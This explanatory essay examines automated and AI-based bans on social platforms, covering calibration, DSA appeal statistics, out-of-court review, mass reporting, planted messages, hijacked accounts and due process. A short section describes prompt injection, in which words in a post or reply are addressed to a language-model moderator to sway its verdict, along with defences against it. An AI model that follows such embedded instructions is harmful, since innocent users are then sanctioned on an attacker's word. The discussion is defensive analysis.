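A company that rents a model may not know when the model has changed. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Overall, the systems they monitored rejected between 1.2% and 3.9% of the material. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse text about abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. The study is only indirect evidence, because refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is very different from banning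 a user. But the researchers also monitored OpenAI's moderation tool, which other companies can use to screen posts. If such a tool changed, a platform that relied on it could start sanctioning different people without having changed its own policy.

### Can a confidence score justify a final ban?

Platforms already let software remove posts automatically when its confidence score is above a set threshold. Before such scores are used to impose final bans, they have to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 99% of verdicts given with 99% confidence are correct.

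In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, on five moderation datasets. Both systems read written rules, as a language model does, but return only a choice and a confidence score. The tests included how accurate the verdicts were when the stated confidence was at least 80%. Jev's scores were useful in several settings for deciding which cases to send to a person, but they were not consistently calibrated. Laya's scores were less useful for identifying its errors.

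A threshold of 80% is far below what a final ban would need, and raising it does not always help. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the non-hateful tweets in the top 0.5% of hate scores. On average, 38% of all tweets in that top band were offensive but did not attack a protected group. The classifiers gave high scores to swearing, so the tweets they scored highest included many of their mistakes.

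A platform could test its own threshold by checking a sample of verdicts above it. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, it would have to check about 3,000 verdicts and find no errors. (If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* verdicts is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*e*.) For one in 10,000, it would have to check about 30,000. It would also have to repeat the test for each language and each new version of the model, which large platforms can afford to do.

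They would still need to know the right answer in each case. Tonneau and colleagues measured how often their trained annotators agreed, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means always. The annotators reached 0.71 for adult content, 0.50 for hate speech and only 0.25 for scams, the category closest to the fraud and deception for which Meta banned Camille Hanson. A platform investigating a scam can also see payments, logins and complaints, which the annotators could not. But if people can't agree on which posts are scams, a score of 99.9% based on the post alone means very little.

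## What do appeals show about wrongful sanctions?

Users in the European Union contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on how platforms moderate, gives users the right to contest a decision with the platform that made it.

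The reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which the platform overturned its original decision, seems to have been higher in the second half of 2025. That was the first period platforms had to report on in a standard format. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of those reports, puts the rate at 39.1%, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints. The increase may not be real, because the compilation counts partial reversals as well as full ones. It also leaves out Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose their outcomes. Without TikTok, the largest contributor, the rate falls to 35.5%.

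The differences between services are much larger than that.

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

Google is unlikely to be right nine times in ten on YouTube and wrong nine times in ten on Google Shopping. A merchant may win a complaint by correcting a price or sending a missing certificate, and the platform may count that as a reversal even if it was right to remove the listing. Platforms also report in different ways. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first standardised reports from eight large platforms and found inconsistent or incomplete data in all of them.

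### Bans, posts and product listings

Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) and *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which cover the first half of the year, are more useful here because they count accounts, posts and listings separately. The figures below come from these reports and cover only the EU. The percentages are approximate because some of the successful complaints date from an earlier period.

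| What the user contested | Complaints | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account termination, Instagram | 11,892,100 | 4,594,613 | 39% |
| Account termination, Facebook | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 23% |
| Removal of a post, Instagram | 1,494,708 | 559,393 | 37% |
| Removal of a post, Facebook | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |
| Removal of a listing, Facebook Marketplace | 141,491 | 11,558 | 8% |
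| Rejected report about a post, Instagram | 514,515 | 39,738 | 8% |
| Rejected report about a post, Facebook | 1,942,363 | 190,252 | 10% |

In the last two rows, someone reported a post, Meta left it up, and that person complained. When such a complaint succeeds, Meta corrects a missed violation, which is the opposite of a wrongful sanction. A reversal rate that covers all complaints counts both kinds of error together.

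Instagram users filed almost eight times as many complaints about terminated accounts as about removed posts. In those six months, Meta terminated 43.7 million Instagram accounts (92% of them automatically) and 108.7 million Facebook accounts (97% automatically), mostly under its account integrity rules. Many of these accounts were presumably fake, with no real user to complain.

The remaining terminations are more revealing. On Instagram, there were 6.5 million of them. Meta received 3.4 million complaints about these and restored 1.7 million accounts, so about half of the complaints succeeded and roughly one account was restored for every four terminated. On Facebook, it restored about one for every eight. Meta terminated 170,708 Instagram accounts for fraud and deception, the accusation against Camille Hanson, and restored 44,864.

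Some restored accounts were not closed by mistake, and Meta makes the same point about restored content. If a hacker uses an account for fraud, Meta may be right to close it and right to reopen it once the owner has regained control. Other accounts are closed by mistake and never restored.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Imagine two platforms that each ban 100,000 accounts and then decide every appeal correctly.

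| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent users among the 100,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Innocent users who appeal | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Guilty users who appeal | 980 | 14,000 |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 18% |
| Error rate of the bans | 2% | 30% |

Platform A makes far fewer mistakes than platform B but has a much higher reversal rate. Most of the users it bans are spammers, who open new accounts instead of appealing, so innocent users file half of the appeals. On platform B, most innocent users don't appeal, while many guilty ones do because they have nothing to lose. A reversal rate of 39% is therefore compatible with almost any error rate.

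Some users, such as the members of a deleted group, can't appeal at all, and someone who has lost access to their email may never see the notice. The Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta doesn't give users a proper way to challenge its decisions, according to a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Platforms may also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who keep filing plainly unfounded ones. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* records that YouTube did this 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025. Those suspensions may have been justified, but if a user is wrongly banned while their complaints aren't being processed, the reversal rate won't include that ban.

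The rate also depends on what a platform counts as an appeal. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. It reports an approval rate of 42%, which would be 47% if it excluded the duplicates.

In an internal appeal, the platform judges its own work, and a strict reviewer produces a lower reversal rate than a lenient one who sees the same cases. Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint, which is fast for a case that may depend on years of someone's posts. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans, and Meta frequently lifted a ban after the BBC had raised the case, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. These reversals show that Meta was sometimes wrong to reject an appeal, but not how often, because journalists presumably pick the most convincing cases.

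The DSA requires platforms to report how accurate their automated systems are. Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", which is the percentage of content its software acted on that Meta later restored. This rate depends on appeals, and it was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta calls it only "directionally approximate", since some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes are never corrected.

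The breakdown by language shows why such a number is hard to interpret. For ordinary posts on Instagram, the rate was 21.3% in Dutch and 6.1% in Spanish. The software may be worse at Dutch, or Dutch speakers may complain more often. Even within Italian, the rate was 6.6% on Instagram and 23.1% on Facebook. Every language on both platforms had a rate above the overall 4.1%, so the overall figure must include a lot of other material that Meta rarely restores. Meta says the measure covers only content, so it has published no equivalent for bans.

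### An outside judge without the evidence

Users in the EU who lose an appeal can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. In principle, it could test bans better than the platforms' own reviews do.

Appeals Centre Europe has rarely received the evidence it needs to review account suspensions. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 records more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which just over 5,000 fell within the centre's scope. It received the relevant content, and so could decide on the evidence, in fewer than 150 cases. It overturned the platform's decision in about 35% of those, or around 50 accounts.

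The Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. This excludes some of the gravest accusations and some of the people with the best reason to appeal. Even if Athenia Rodney had lived in the EU, the Centre would have excluded her case on two grounds, because it involved hackers and alleged child exploitation material.

In eligible cases, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send something else, such as the user's profile bio. Some argue that bans for repeated violations are outside the Centre's remit, which the Centre disputes. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

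If a platform doesn't supply the material within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, which rules for the user without judging the case. Default decisions made up 72% of all the Centre's decisions that year, including those in disputes about posts.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| For the platform, after review | 1,193 |
| Against the platform, after review | 1,714 |
| Against the platform, by default | 7,378 |

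Counting every ruling against a platform, users won 88% of the time at Appeals Centre Europe. Among the cases the Centre reviewed, the figure is 59%, and for suspensions it is 35%. Other headline numbers have the same problem. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, out-of-court bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, but that total probably includes many default decisions. The European Commission gives a figure of 52% for cases closed in the first half of the year. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) says that more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions overturned the platform's decision, but that figure alone doesn't show how many were findings of error and how many resulted from a missing file.

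A default decision often doesn't help the user much. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 241 out-of-court decisions about Instagram, 195 of them against it, and reported implementing the decisions in 23% of disputes.

A default decision shows that the platform didn't defend the ban, but not whether it could have. Platforms can have reasons for withholding evidence other than a lack of it, although a court might well conclude that a company which does so probably has none. YouTube said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. It has since signed a data-sharing agreement and sent its first cases.

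The 35% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate either, even for people who took their case to the Centre. The platforms determined which cases it could review, and they may have supplied the ones easiest to defend or easiest to find. If the Centre had 5,000 eligible cases and reviewed 150, of which 52 bans were wrong and 98 were right, the error rate across all 5,000 could be anywhere from about 1%, if every unreviewed ban was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

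The Centre's test is also narrower than whether someone deserved a permanent ban. In one case it upheld TikTok's suspension of a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. In another, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and cancel the strike, and TikTok complied. In each case the Centre assessed a single post. If a ban rests on ten strikes, checking the last one can expose a mistake but can't show that the other nine were correct.

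### The minimum number of mistakes

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, propose in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that appeals can still be used to find the smallest number of wrongful removals a platform can have made. Their paper is purely theoretical and reports no data from Meta or anyone else.

The idea is simple. Each time a platform reverses a removal because it was wrong on the original evidence, it concedes one mistake. There may be many more that nobody appealed, but there can't be fewer. If *R* is the number of genuine reversals and *F* is the number of wrongful removals, then

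*R* ≤ *F*

*R* can't exceed *F*, no matter who appeals. If only the angriest or best-informed users do, *R* will be far below *F*, so appeals can be a poor way to estimate the error rate, but they still provide a sound minimum.

In the paper's illustration, a platform makes one million automated removals with an error budget of 3%, or 30,000 mistakes. Users appeal, and the platform reverses 47,000 removals. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, so the platform has missed its target even if the other 953,000 were all correct.

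Some reversals may not be genuine admissions of error. The reviewer may have made a mistake, or restored a post as a favour. If *ε* is the share of such reversals and *D* is the number of removals, the error rate is at least

(1 − *ε*)*R* / *D*

With these numbers, the platform meets its 3% target only if (1 − *ε*) × 47,000 is at most 30,000, which means *ε* must be at least 1 − 30,000/47,000, or about 36.2%. To claim it met the target, the platform would have to argue that more than a third of the appeals it granted were not real corrections. If all the reversals are genuine, the platform exceeds the 30,000 limit once about 64% of the 47,000 have arrived, so the miss can be detected before every appeal is in.

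The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the million removals, and the platform counts each only once.
- The reviewer on appeal had the same evidence as the original system and applied the same version of the policy equally strictly.
- The reviewer was competent to recognise a mistake, apart from the share of false concessions that *ε* allows for.
- The platform set the target before it knew the results, and the target applies to this particular set of removals.

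"Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own policy, so a sanction that correctly applies an unfair policy doesn't count as wrong.

In the first half of 2025, the number of Instagram accounts that Meta restored after complaints in the EU was 10.5% of the number it terminated. If the method's assumptions held for these bans, at least one termination in ten would have been wrongful. Even if only half of the restorations were real corrections, the minimum would still be above 5%, or more than two million accounts.

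But some of the assumptions clearly fail. Meta counts restorations in the period when they happen, so some are for accounts it terminated earlier. This matters little if the numbers are steady, but a wave of bans in late 2024 could have inflated the result. The requirement of identical evidence is harder to meet for bans than for posts, because users often get an account back by proving their identity or that they were hacked. Agarwal and colleagues would treat that as a new decision, not an admission of error. So the 10.5% is a good reason to examine Instagram's bans, though it isn't a proven minimum.

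On Facebook, restored accounts amounted to only 0.8% of terminated ones. The count can be low because the system is accurate, because wrongly banned users didn't appeal, or because Meta rejected their appeals, so it doesn't show that the other 99.2% of terminations were right. Agarwal and colleagues insist that such a result be recorded only as the absence of a contradiction, never as proof that the system is sound. A platform could even lower the count by granting fewer appeals. If the software and the reviewers misread a dialect in the same way, its speakers will also lose their appeals, and the method won't detect the error.

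For posts, Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of mistakes that appeals correct. On Facebook in the EU, the posts that Meta restored after complaints in the first half of 2025 equalled 3.3% of those it removed. Its worldwide precision figure for Facebook in the following quarter implies that nearly a tenth of removals were wrong. If a similar error rate applied to the EU removals, appeals corrected about a third of the mistakes. The rate may have been different, since the two figures cover different places and months.

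A platform might audit a random sample of removals, calculate the highest plausible number of mistakes, and raise an alarm if reversals exceed it. Agarwal and colleagues show that this alarm tests the audit, not the moderation. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the permitted number of mistakes rises too, so the alarm doesn't go off. The comparison has to be with a target the platform set in advance.

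EU law requires platforms to disclose their accuracy but not to commit to an accuracy target, and it lets them choose how to define accuracy. A platform may define it as the share of decisions that it did not later overturn, as Meta's automation overturn rate in effect does. Appeals then can't show that the figure is wrong, because the platform calculated it from appeals.

### What platforms would have to publish

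To find the error rate of automated permanent bans, someone has to check bans that nobody appealed. Agarwal and colleagues list what a platform must disclose before outsiders can test its claims about removals. Adapted to bans, with a random sample added, the list would be:

- the number of permanent bans that software imposed alone in a given period, separated by rule, language, country and version of the system, with fake accounts counted apart from accounts that real people used;
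- how many of those bans resulted from accumulated strikes and how many from a single grave violation;
- how many of the banned users could appeal, how many did, and whether a person or software decided each appeal;
- the number of those same bans that the platform later reversed, however late, and the reason in each case, such as an original mistake, new evidence, a recovered account, a change of policy or the repair of a bug;
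- the result of a fresh review of a random sample of the bans, including those that nobody appealed, with the size of the sample and the margin of error;
- the result of a similar review of rejected and granted appeals, to show how often the appeal itself went wrong;
- the error rate that the platform had set as its limit, and the date on which it did so.

The random sample would provide the estimate, and outsiders could use the other figures to check it. If reviewers examined 2,000 randomly chosen bans and found 100 to be wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take one percentage point. The reviewers would need to see the whole account, including earlier strikes, because the last post may not explain the ban. Reviewers from outside the company would be less likely to overlook the same errors as its staff.

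Meta publishes how many accounts it terminates, how many of those terminations are automated, and how many complaints succeed. It doesn't link restored accounts to a particular set of bans or give the reasons for restoring them, and it publishes precision only for posts. The EU's public database of moderation decisions can't supply the missing information. Earlier research cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that the database had no explicit way to record some actions against accounts.

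Platforms can fairly object that a breakdown by rule, country and language would produce thousands of categories, many too small to sample. A company that must publish a target also has a reason to choose a lax one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring targets only where there are enough cases to test them, and making the platform publish the target it uses internally. Limiting targets in this way would leave small languages with the least protection. In 2025 Meta listed three reviewers for Estonian and one for Maltese across Facebook and Instagram, so even a modest sample of bans in those languages would take a long time to check.

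## How do attackers get innocent users banned?

Attackers can file false reports in bulk, plant forbidden material on a victim, or take over the victim's account and break the rules with it. Each method exploits a different part of the system, and a model that makes fewer ordinary mistakes may be just as vulnerable. An audit of past bans measures how often the system was wrong under the conditions of the time, but that rate can rise quickly once people learn to cause mistakes on purpose.

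### Mass reporting

Platforms use reports to help decide what to check. In mass reporting, people exploit this by coordinating false reports against one user. If the system treats the number of reports as evidence, the campaign makes the victim look guilty. Even if reports only determine what the system checks, the victim gets checked far more often than other users.

Creators described mass-reporting campaigns before language models took over much of moderation. For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed social media creators in depth about their experiences of mass reporting and found that attackers had used tools meant for community governance to harass them. The creators had to stay visible to earn a living, which exposed them to attack, and they had few places to turn for help afterwards. Because the study covered only people who had experienced mass reporting,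 it can't show how common these campaigns are or how often they fail.

In March 2026 Adonay Berhane, Ethiopia's most-followed TikTok creator, told his 5.4 million followers that he might be posting his last video. TikTok had removed much of his content for rule violations, and he blamed coordinated reports. Sugebo (2026) says in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* that many other Ethiopian creators tell similar stories and that some believe people can pay to have an account taken down, but adds that these claims still need verification.

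TikTok replied that the article misunderstood its moderation and cited only a few anecdotal opinions as evidence of mass-reporting services. The company says it acts on "violations of our rules, not the number of reports we have received", in a statement included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*.

The sanctions against Berhane are better documented than their cause. Creators infer that there was a campaign from the timing and their rivalries, but a model that handles Amharic badly could produce the same wave of removals without any attacker. Sugebo himself points out that models have had little training data in Ethiopia's main languages.

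Mass reporting could work even if TikTok's description is accurate. Suppose its checks wrongly find a violation in 1% of innocent videos. An attacker who gets 200 of a creator's videos checked would cause two wrongful strikes on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker can raise that chance by reporting the videos a machine is most likely to misread, such as those with sarcasm or reclaimed slurs. TikTok could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many reports preceded each removal and how many came from connected accounts.

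### Why ten reports may count as one

Honest reports are informative, so it is tempting to add them up. Suppose 1% of accounts break the rules, and any given user is five times as likely to report a violator as an innocent account. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of guilt by five. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after *k* independent reports they are

odds of guilt = (1/99) × 5ᵏ

| Reports | Probability of guilt if the reports are independent | If one organiser is behind them all |
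|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 56% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 5% |

Reports are independent in this sense if each person looked at the account and made up their own mind. If one person runs ten accounts, or persuades nine friends to join in, the ten reports reflect only one judgement. If that person would have reported the victim whatever the victim had done, even 5% is too high, because the reports carry no information about guilt and the probability stays at 1%.

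A platform often can't tell honest reports from organised false ones. If it has a million accounts, of which 10,000 break the rules, and one violator in ten attracts ten honest reports, then 1,000 guilty accounts have ten reports each. If attackers organise ten false reports against one in every 1,000 innocent accounts, another 990 accounts reach the same total. If the platform banned every account with ten reports, almost half of those banned would be innocent. It could raise the threshold to 50, but an organiser with enough accounts can reach that too, while many real violators never will.

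### Planted material

An attacker who plants forbidden material exploits how the software links that material to a person. The software may correctly recognise that a message offers sex for money and still ban the person who received it, so better recognition of such messages wouldn't help the victim.

*Send. Unsent. Suspended*, by Dismislab, which researches online disinformation in Bangladesh, investigates five cases there. Meta suspended the Facebook accounts of two journalists and three activists on 21 and 22 May 2026. All five said that strangers had sent them messages shortly beforehand and that the messages had then disappeared. One of the activists, Zayan Ahmed Rony, had read enough to see that the content was sexual and had not replied. Meta cited adult sexual solicitation in three of the cases and human exploitation in another, while the fifth user never learned the reason.

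A Facebook network that supports the Awami League, the party ousted in Bangladesh's 2024 uprising, claimed responsibility for a wider campaign of takedowns. Dismislab could not verify the claim. It found about a dozen online videos that claimed to teach people how to get an account suspended this way. Meta did not answer Dismislab's questions.

Dismislab could not establish whether the planted messages caused the suspensions or whether AI was involved, but the circumstantial evidence for a deliberate attack is strong, especially for the journalist Zyma Islam. The profile that had contacted her in May wrote to her again on 30 June, and Meta suspended her account a second time soon after. She got it back on 10 July. The evidence that AI made these decisions is weaker, since a hurried human reviewer could have made the same mistake.

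Meta's rules allow it to ban people for their interactions as well as their posts, which can help against traffickers who avoid posting anything incriminating. But anyone can create an interaction with a stranger by writing to them, so a safe version of the rule would have to depend on what the recipient did next.

Rony's account was verified, but he still lost it permanently, along with photos and videos of the 2024 uprising. Kazi Majharul Islam, another of the activists, appealed without success and said he doesn't have time to rebuild his audience.

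### Hijacked accounts

Hijackers exploit the assumption that the person using an account is its owner. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, the organiser of JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned her over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, and The Next Web reports that she also complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success.

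Rodney's identity documents could prove that she owned the accounts, but not who had posted the material. Meta's login records would have been better evidence, but she had no access to them. It is also unknown whether the hackers meant to get her banned or wanted the accounts for some other purpose and triggered the ban by accident.

Hackers took over the Instagram profile of the Brazilian journalist Emília Bizzotto and allegedly used it to distribute illegal content. Instagram suspended her twice, starting in December. She got the account back on 6 July 2026, after a long court battle and questions from a reporter, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. Bizzotto works with brands and appears on television, and she says she can't put a figure on the damage to her reputation. Meta declined to comment.

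Other banned users can only guess whether an attacker was responsible. In the Spokesman-Recorder's *When Meta Deletes You* (2026), a journalist wonders whether a hacker posted something obscene from her account or whether AI misclassified a discussion of Jeffrey Epstein. Meta mentioned its duty to report suspected child exploitation but didn't tell her which post was at fault, and it ruled out a further review. Either guess could be right, because journalists make enemies but are also banned by mistake. LatAm Journalism Review describes a small Brazilian newspaper that lost its Facebook page because Meta's system wrongly flagged three job advertisements as fraud.

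Users can lose control of an account without having been careless. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that a flaw in Meta's customer service chatbot let hackers reset other people's passwords. One target was the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017 and began to post messages deriding President Trump. Although this was a security failure unrelated to moderation, it makes "I didn't post that" a more credible defence than a platform might assume.

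### Instructions hidden in the content

In policy-as-prompt moderation, a language model receives both the platform's rules and the user's post as text, so it can treat words in the post as instructions. Older classifiers don't have this weakness. Attackers exploit it by writing text addressed to the model, a technique called prompt injection.

An attacker who can place words in what a moderator reads may be able to influence the verdict on someone else, as well as get their own forbidden posts approved. Moderators often have to read things that the accused user didn't write, such as replies, quoted posts, text in a shared image or the explanation attached to a report. Nobody has shown that attackers influenced verdicts on other users this way in Bangladesh or Ethiopia.

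Engineers can mark the user's text as untrusted, train the model to ignore instructions in it and have a second model check the verdict. These measures make an attack harder, but Neumann and colleagues' objection that no prompt can guarantee a model's behaviour is especially strong when someone is trying to subvert the model. It is safer to limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text. If it can only recommend a ban, a successful attack produces a bad recommendation, which someone can still reject.

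### Which defences work?

One defence against mass reporting is to give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were accurate. Some old evidence for this comes from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site where human inspectors checked reports of abuse. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that the number of reports each user filed was highly correlated with the number that inspectors upheld. Most people therefore reported honestly, even though Yahoo didn't penalise false reports. But a site-wide correlation could still hide a few campaigns against a few victims, and an attacker can build up a good record by reporting real spam first.

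A reporter's track record is reliable only if their past reports were judged correctly. If a platform judges reports using a model that performs poorly in Amharic, it will reject accurate reports of abuse in that language, and the people who filed them will look unreliable. The platform will then take their next report less seriously.

A platform can also look for signs of coordination, such as many new accounts reporting the same person within minutes. But honest users sometimes report in groups too, as when thousands of people report a popular account at once for posting a threat, or a victim of harassment asks friends to help. The platform therefore shouldn't dismiss reports that look coordinated, but it can count them as one report.

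Treating a thousand reports as one works best if the platform uses reports only to decide what to check, as TikTok says it does. The platform then misses little, because a single credible report of a threat is enough to prompt a check. Because repeated checks can produce repeated errors, the platform could also treat all the violations it finds through one reporting campaign as a single case, so that a couple of errors among 200 videos don't add up to several strikes. This rule would also benefit serial offenders, so it should not cover grave violations.

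Checking the content doesn't protect users against planted material or hijacking, because the forbidden material really is there. The platform has to find out who put it there. It can check whether the recipient of a message replied, and whether someone logged in from a new device just before the account's behaviour changed. It needs to rely on its own records rather than the user's word, because real offenders will also blame hackers. Those records won't settle every case, for instance if the attacker used the victim's own phone. A hold can protect other people while the platform investigates.

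### Penalties for false reports

The DSA lets platforms stop processing notices (reports of content) and complaints (appeals) from people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded ones. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded complaints than for unfounded notices. It counts 1,654,304 suspensions for complaints and 438 for notices in the second half of 2025.

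That would be an alarming imbalance, since platforms would be punishing banned users who protest thousands of times as often as the people who may have reported them falsely. But the larger number probably counts appeals rather than people. YouTube accounts for 1,516,915 of it, or 92%. Google says in its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the previous six months, that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain. The report does list 114,362 individual appeals about YouTube advertisements as suspended or not processed. Maynard, who compiled the later figures, by default adds Google's numbers for advertisements to those for ordinary content. The 1.5 million are therefore most likely appeals, many or all of them about advertisements, and one advertiser may have filed a large number of them.

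The smaller figure is more plausible as a count of people. Google alone suspended 67 users for unfounded notices in the first half of 2025, when it received about 1.7 million notices across its services. But the 67 includes only users suspended over legal notices, which allege that something is illegal. It excludes people who misuse the ordinary report button to allege a breach of the platform's own rules. If other platforms count in the same way, the 438 figure provides almost no information about mass reporting.

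Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users' right to complain in the first half of 2025, about 600 times the number of users Google suspended for unfounded notices. Most of the users who lost this right were presumably merchants who had kept resubmitting the same listing, so even this comparison doesn't show that platforms are lenient towards attackers.

Google first warns people who misuse legal notices. If they continue, it closes their requests unread for up to six months. This may stop a persistent individual, but someone with many disposable accounts can switch to another.

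Harsher penalties for malicious reports could also deter honest people from reporting. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents asked platforms to prevent malicious reports, but users also wanted platforms to hide reporters' identities so that the people they reported couldn't retaliate. Someone might not report a threat from a violent former partner if they could lose their own account when an AI moderator fails to detect the threat. Platforms should therefore penalize reporters only when there is evidence of deception, such as one person running many accounts, and not just because a report was rejected.

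One person can make a false legal claim without recruiting a crowd. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that people can use the DSA and data protection law to pressure platforms into removing criticism by calling it defamation, although the same laws give users more protection. Participants in a Web Foundation workshop on malicious flagging wanted more transparency and due process, and asked governments and civil society groups to help the affected users.

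### Why a final ban is worth more to an attacker

Imagine a shopkeeper who earns an extra €20 a day while a competitor is banned. An attack costs €50 and succeeds one time in ten. If *s* is the chance of success, *v* the daily benefit, *d* the number of days the ban lasts and *c* the cost, the expected profit is

*svd* − *c*

If the platform restores the competitor's account after two days, the attack brings in €4 on average, for a net loss of €46. If the ban is final and the benefit lasts a year, it brings in €730, for a profit of €680. The platform's software is equally easy to fool in both cases, but the attack is profitable only in the second. If the takedown market that Ethiopian creators describe exists, its sellers could charge more for bans that nobody can reverse.

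Final bans also make attacks harder to discover. A platform learns about new methods partly from victims who appeal and explain what happened. If it refuses to hear appeals, it records these victims' bans as correct and may use those decisions to train its next model. Dismislab recognised the pattern in Bangladesh only because it could compare several victims' stories.

Reversing bans does less to discourage an attacker who needs the victim silent for just a day, for example before an election. The outage that silenced No Kings during its protests happened without an attacker, but someone who caused a similar one on purpose would still have achieved their aim even if Meta apologised that evening. An attacker can also try again after the victim returns, as seems to have happened to Zyma Islam. Once a platform has restored an account after an apparent attack, it should require stronger evidence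 before suspending the same person on the same grounds.

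## What does fair procedure require before a permanent ban?

Meta accused Camille Hanson of fraud and deception but never told her which post had broken its rules, so she had nothing specific to answer. Lawyers call fair procedure due process. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that the essence of due process is giving a person who faces a serious loss "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

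Fair procedure for a permanent ban requires that users be able to find out the rules in advance. The platform must notify them of the ban and give reasons, naming both the rule and the conduct that broke it. Users must have a chance to answer, and someone impartial must judge the answer. The penalty must also be proportionate, a requirement that comes mainly from human rights law. Under that law, a restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires.

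If one of these elements is missing, the others may be worth little. A user who doesn't know the reason for a ban can only guess at a defence. One journalist wondered whether she had lost her account because of a hacker or a discussion of Jeffrey Epstein. A right to appeal doesn't help much if the same software rejects the appeal on the same evidence.

### A hearing before or after the loss

Eldridge, the man in the Supreme Court case, had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered. He disputed this by letter. The agency stopped the payments anyway, and he sued, arguing that it owed him a hearing first. Six of the eight judges who took part ruled against him. They weighed three factors:

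1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
3. what the extra safeguard would cost the government and the public.

The judge Richard Posner describes this as minimising the combined cost of mistakes and procedure, as the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron notes in *Technological Due Process* (2008). On that reading, a platform should review a ban beforehand if

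*gL* > *c* + *h*

Here *g* is how much prior review lowers the chance of a wrongful ban, *L* is the loss that a later appeal couldn't repair, *c* is the cost of the review, and *h* is the expected harm to other people during the review. The next two examples use invented amounts.

Suppose an hour-old account has sent the same link to 5,000 strangers. If human review before a ban lowers the chance of a wrongful ban by 0.1 percentage points, and a wrongful ban would cost the owner €20, the expected benefit of review is two cents. That doesn't justify spending one euro on a review, and more people would receive the link while the platform waited. An automated ban with a later appeal is fair here, but only because the account is new and is so clearly sending spam. This conclusion doesn't apply to a ten-year-old shop page that software has labelled as spam.

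Suppose the software accuses that shop of fraud. If a wrongful ban would lose the owner €20,000 and prior review lowers the chance of one by five percentage points, the review saves an expected €1,000, far more than an hour of a specialist's time costs. The platform can protect customers during the review with a hold, but the shop loses orders while the hold lasts, so the review has to be quick.

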